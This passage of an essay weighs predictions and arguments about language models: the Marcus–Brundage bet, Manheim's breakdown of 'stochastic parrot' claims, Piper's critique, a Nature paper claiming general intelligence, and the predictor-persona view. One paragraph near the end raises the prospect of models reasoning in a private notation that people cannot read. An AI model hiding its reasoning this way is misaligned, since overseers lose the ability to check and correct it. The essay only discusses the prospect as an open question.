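Brundage therefore needs at least a 91% chance of winning for the bet to favour him. Marcus only needs to think his own chance is above 9%, so his acceptance is weak evidence of how confident he is. On the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, 54 early forecasters gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning. If Marcus wins, that result will have been about 9 times as likely under their forecast as under one giving Brundage a 91% chance. If Brundage wins, that result will have been about 5 times as likely under the 91% forecast as under theirs.

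One of Marcus's proposed tasks is to convert arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check. In 2026 AI systems wrote very long formal proofs. The judges must still decide whether such work satisfies the word "arbitrary", because a system may succeed with its own proofs and fail with other people's.

Optimists who gave dates also made mistakes. Elon Musk forecast that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, which *2025 in AI predictions* rates as mostly false. Aidan McLau made a forecast specific enough to check, giving a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. None did, but a 60% forecast allows for a miss, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with a different company's model arrived less than eleven months after the deadline.

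### The critics' case

Manheim complains that people use the phrase "stochastic parrot" without saying which argument they mean. His essay separates seven claims, and this table uses his names for them.

| Name | Claim about language models | What could count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Markovian | They only record how often pieces of text follow each other | Internal representations such as Othello-GPT's board |
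| Unreasoning | They lack the internal operations that make up reasoning | Studies of the network, if the critic says which operations |
| Optimization-artifact | Their skill is brittle and collapses on unfamiliar problems | Success on new problems |
| Frozen knowledge | They can't update their beliefs after training | Learning from the prompt, unless only changed parameters count |
| Social normative | They can't take part in reasoning because nobody can hold them answerable | No test result |
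| Teleological | They have no goals of their own | Goals that persist across situations, unless the critic says that these aren't genuine |
| Spiritual | They lack consciousness, a soul or something similar | No test result |

Manheim argues that this vagueness lets people with very different beliefs form what the researcher Andrew Critch calls a conflationary alliance, in which they agree on a phrase but not on what it means. A critic whose version of the claim has failed can then switch to another without admitting it. In *Here's An Example Of How To Make A Debate Less Stupid*, Singal praises the essay for making this point and compares the phrase to political labels that people support or oppose without defining them.

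The list is useful, but a commenter on the essay pointed out that it has no separate entry for the 2020 paper's main argument, that words must connect to something outside language. The commenter also disputed Manheim's suggestion that the 2021 definition describes simple Markov chains, since Bender and colleagues discussed how much language models had changed since early models that counted word sequences.

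An alliance can also appear to move the goalposts when none of its members has. If one critic says models will fail at new problems and another says they can't be accountable, success at new problems proves only the first wrong. Someone who reads only headlines may still see a single group of sceptics changing its argument. The charge holds against a person who made the first claim, was proved wrong, and then said they had meant the second. The commenter suspected that, as models improved, sceptics had increasingly moved towards claims that are true by definition. Bender's statements of 2020 and 2026 partly fit that pattern, but one person's record can't establish a trend.

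Kelsey Piper's essay in The Argument criticizes how journalists use the idea. Her example is Tyler Austin Harper, who wrote in The Atlantic in June 2025 that language models "do not, cannot, and will not" understand anything. According to Piper, he kept promoting the article as an answer to the claim that AI would soon transform employment. If so, he was using a description of how models work to forecast their effect on jobs. That forecast doesn't follow, because a machine can replace workers without understanding anything, as mechanical looms did.

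To show what a pure text predictor is like, Piper asked the base version of GPT-2 who was president in 1880. It continued her question with an invented history of somebody's career. Claude had installed the model at her request in less than five minutes, while modifying a video game for her in another window. When the game crashed, Claude found her screenshot of the error message, explained the fault and fixed it.

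Piper's demonstration compares models that differ in both size and training. GPT-2 is a small model from 2019, as she partly acknowledges, while Claude is far larger and has also been post-trained. GPT-3 was a pure text predictor like GPT-2, but in 2020 it answered many questions correctly when its prompt contained a few examples. Her claim that almost all of a model's intelligent behaviour comes from later training is therefore stronger than her example can support. The evidence on whether reward training adds new abilities is also mixed.

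She also asks how a system that only produces the most likely next token could write deliberately surprising text on request. A predictor could, because surprising text is the likely continuation of such a request. One reader objected in the comments that all language models are still next-token predictors and that later training only shifts their predictions. The reader is right about how the models produce text, but after reward training their probabilities no longer estimate what a person would write. The same reader asked where the flood of new software was if the tools were so good. This is a better question than the argument about tokens, because Demirer, Musolff and Yang measured a small rise in software releases.

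The boldest critics, four academics at the University of California San Diego, argued in Nature that current language models already have general intelligence by reasonable standards (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*). Erika Johnson's account for the university describes three tiers of evidence. The lowest is adequate conversation, the middle includes gold-medal results at an Olympiad and doctoral-level problem solving in several subjects, and the highest is revolutionary scientific discovery, which few people achieve. The four thought leading models had reached the lower two.

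Johnson describes the parrot objection as the claim that models recombine patterns without genuine understanding, "and therefore must fail on truly new problems". Many people drew that forecast of failure from the phrase "stochastic parrot", and it has done badly. The 2021 paper doesn't state it. It is fairer to attribute it to Bender and Koller, who argued in 2020 that a system without meaning would have to memorise endless responses.

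Some philosophers thought that Chen and colleagues had changed their own test. In the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, Daniel Story noted that they first define general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. But when they respond to the objection that models have no bodies, they dismiss tasks that involve movement as a bias in favour of humans, even though their definition was already based on what humans can do. Story's objection is a good one, because Chen and colleagues could reasonably have left out physical tasks, but they should have done so in the definition, before assessing the models.

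Tim Maudlin made a more basic objection, that good output alone doesn't establish intelligence because how a system produces the output matters too. In principle, an enormous table could list a sensible reply to every possible conversation, and nobody would call the table intelligent. Philosophers had made this point long before language models existed, so he didn't invent it to avoid recent results. Researchers can also look for relevant evidence inside networks, since a lookup table wouldn't contain a game board that it updated after each move, or choose a rhyme in advance. Such studies address his objection more directly than another exam score would.

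### How persona authors handle contrary evidence

Marks and colleagues published after most of the results, so they have had little time to move the goalposts. But they attribute errors that no person would make to the limits of the underlying model, so their account can accommodate failures without being revised. Anyone who accepts it can explain a humanlike answer by the character the model plays and an unhumanlike one by those limits.

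The explanation that the Assistant fails at a task because the underlying model can't do it is testable. If it is correct, no other character the model plays should be able to do the task either, given the same tools and the same number of steps. If another character reliably succeeds, the failure must come from something about the Assistant. Letter counting fits the explanation so far, because models do much better at it when they have room to reason, which increases what they can do without changing the character.

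Proponents of the predictor-persona view leave open whether it predicts that models will come to reason in a private language. This is honest, and it means they can't later take credit or blame for the outcome, but it is also a large omission. A character learned from human text would presumably think in something like human language, while training on rewards might favour any notation that works. GPT-6 Astra's shorthand for the ARC-AGI-3 games is a mild example of such notation, though a person taking notes on a game might write something similar. If reasoning that people can't read became common, an account of the Assistant as a humanlike character would need at least one more premise to explain it.

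They handled their coin-toss experiment more openly. They reported a result that fit poorly with the strict form of their view, and suggested that the Assistant's traits may have spread beyond its own lines. That explanation would support only a looser version of the view, so they narrowed their claim, and they said so when they reported the result. However, the looser version rules out less, and they would need to say how far the traits could spread before the view was wrong.

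Earlier writers on the predictor-persona side also limited their claims before the results came in. For example, janus applied the simulator idea only to models trained on prediction. Some of janus's defenders have since answered that "simulator" had only meant a simulation of text. Like the remix reply, this makes the idea harder to test, because any system that generates text one token at a time would qualify, and no result could show that a language model isn't a simulator.

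If the commenter quoted earlier is right, Yudkowsky also retreated without saying so, by defending only a weaker form of his claim that predicting text is harder than being a human. Many readers will have seen only the stronger form.

nostalgebraist has a more mixed record. The forecast that GPT-4 wouldn't be very useful was specific enough to fail, and it did. The later report that characters were becoming less coherent fits awkwardly with *the void*, because a reader of that essay might have expected more training to fill in a character whom developers had left unspecified. To settle the disagreement with Marks and colleagues, who had the contrary impression, researchers could give successive models the same set of personal questions in many different contexts and compare how much the answers vary, after agreeing in advance how much variation would count as incoherent.
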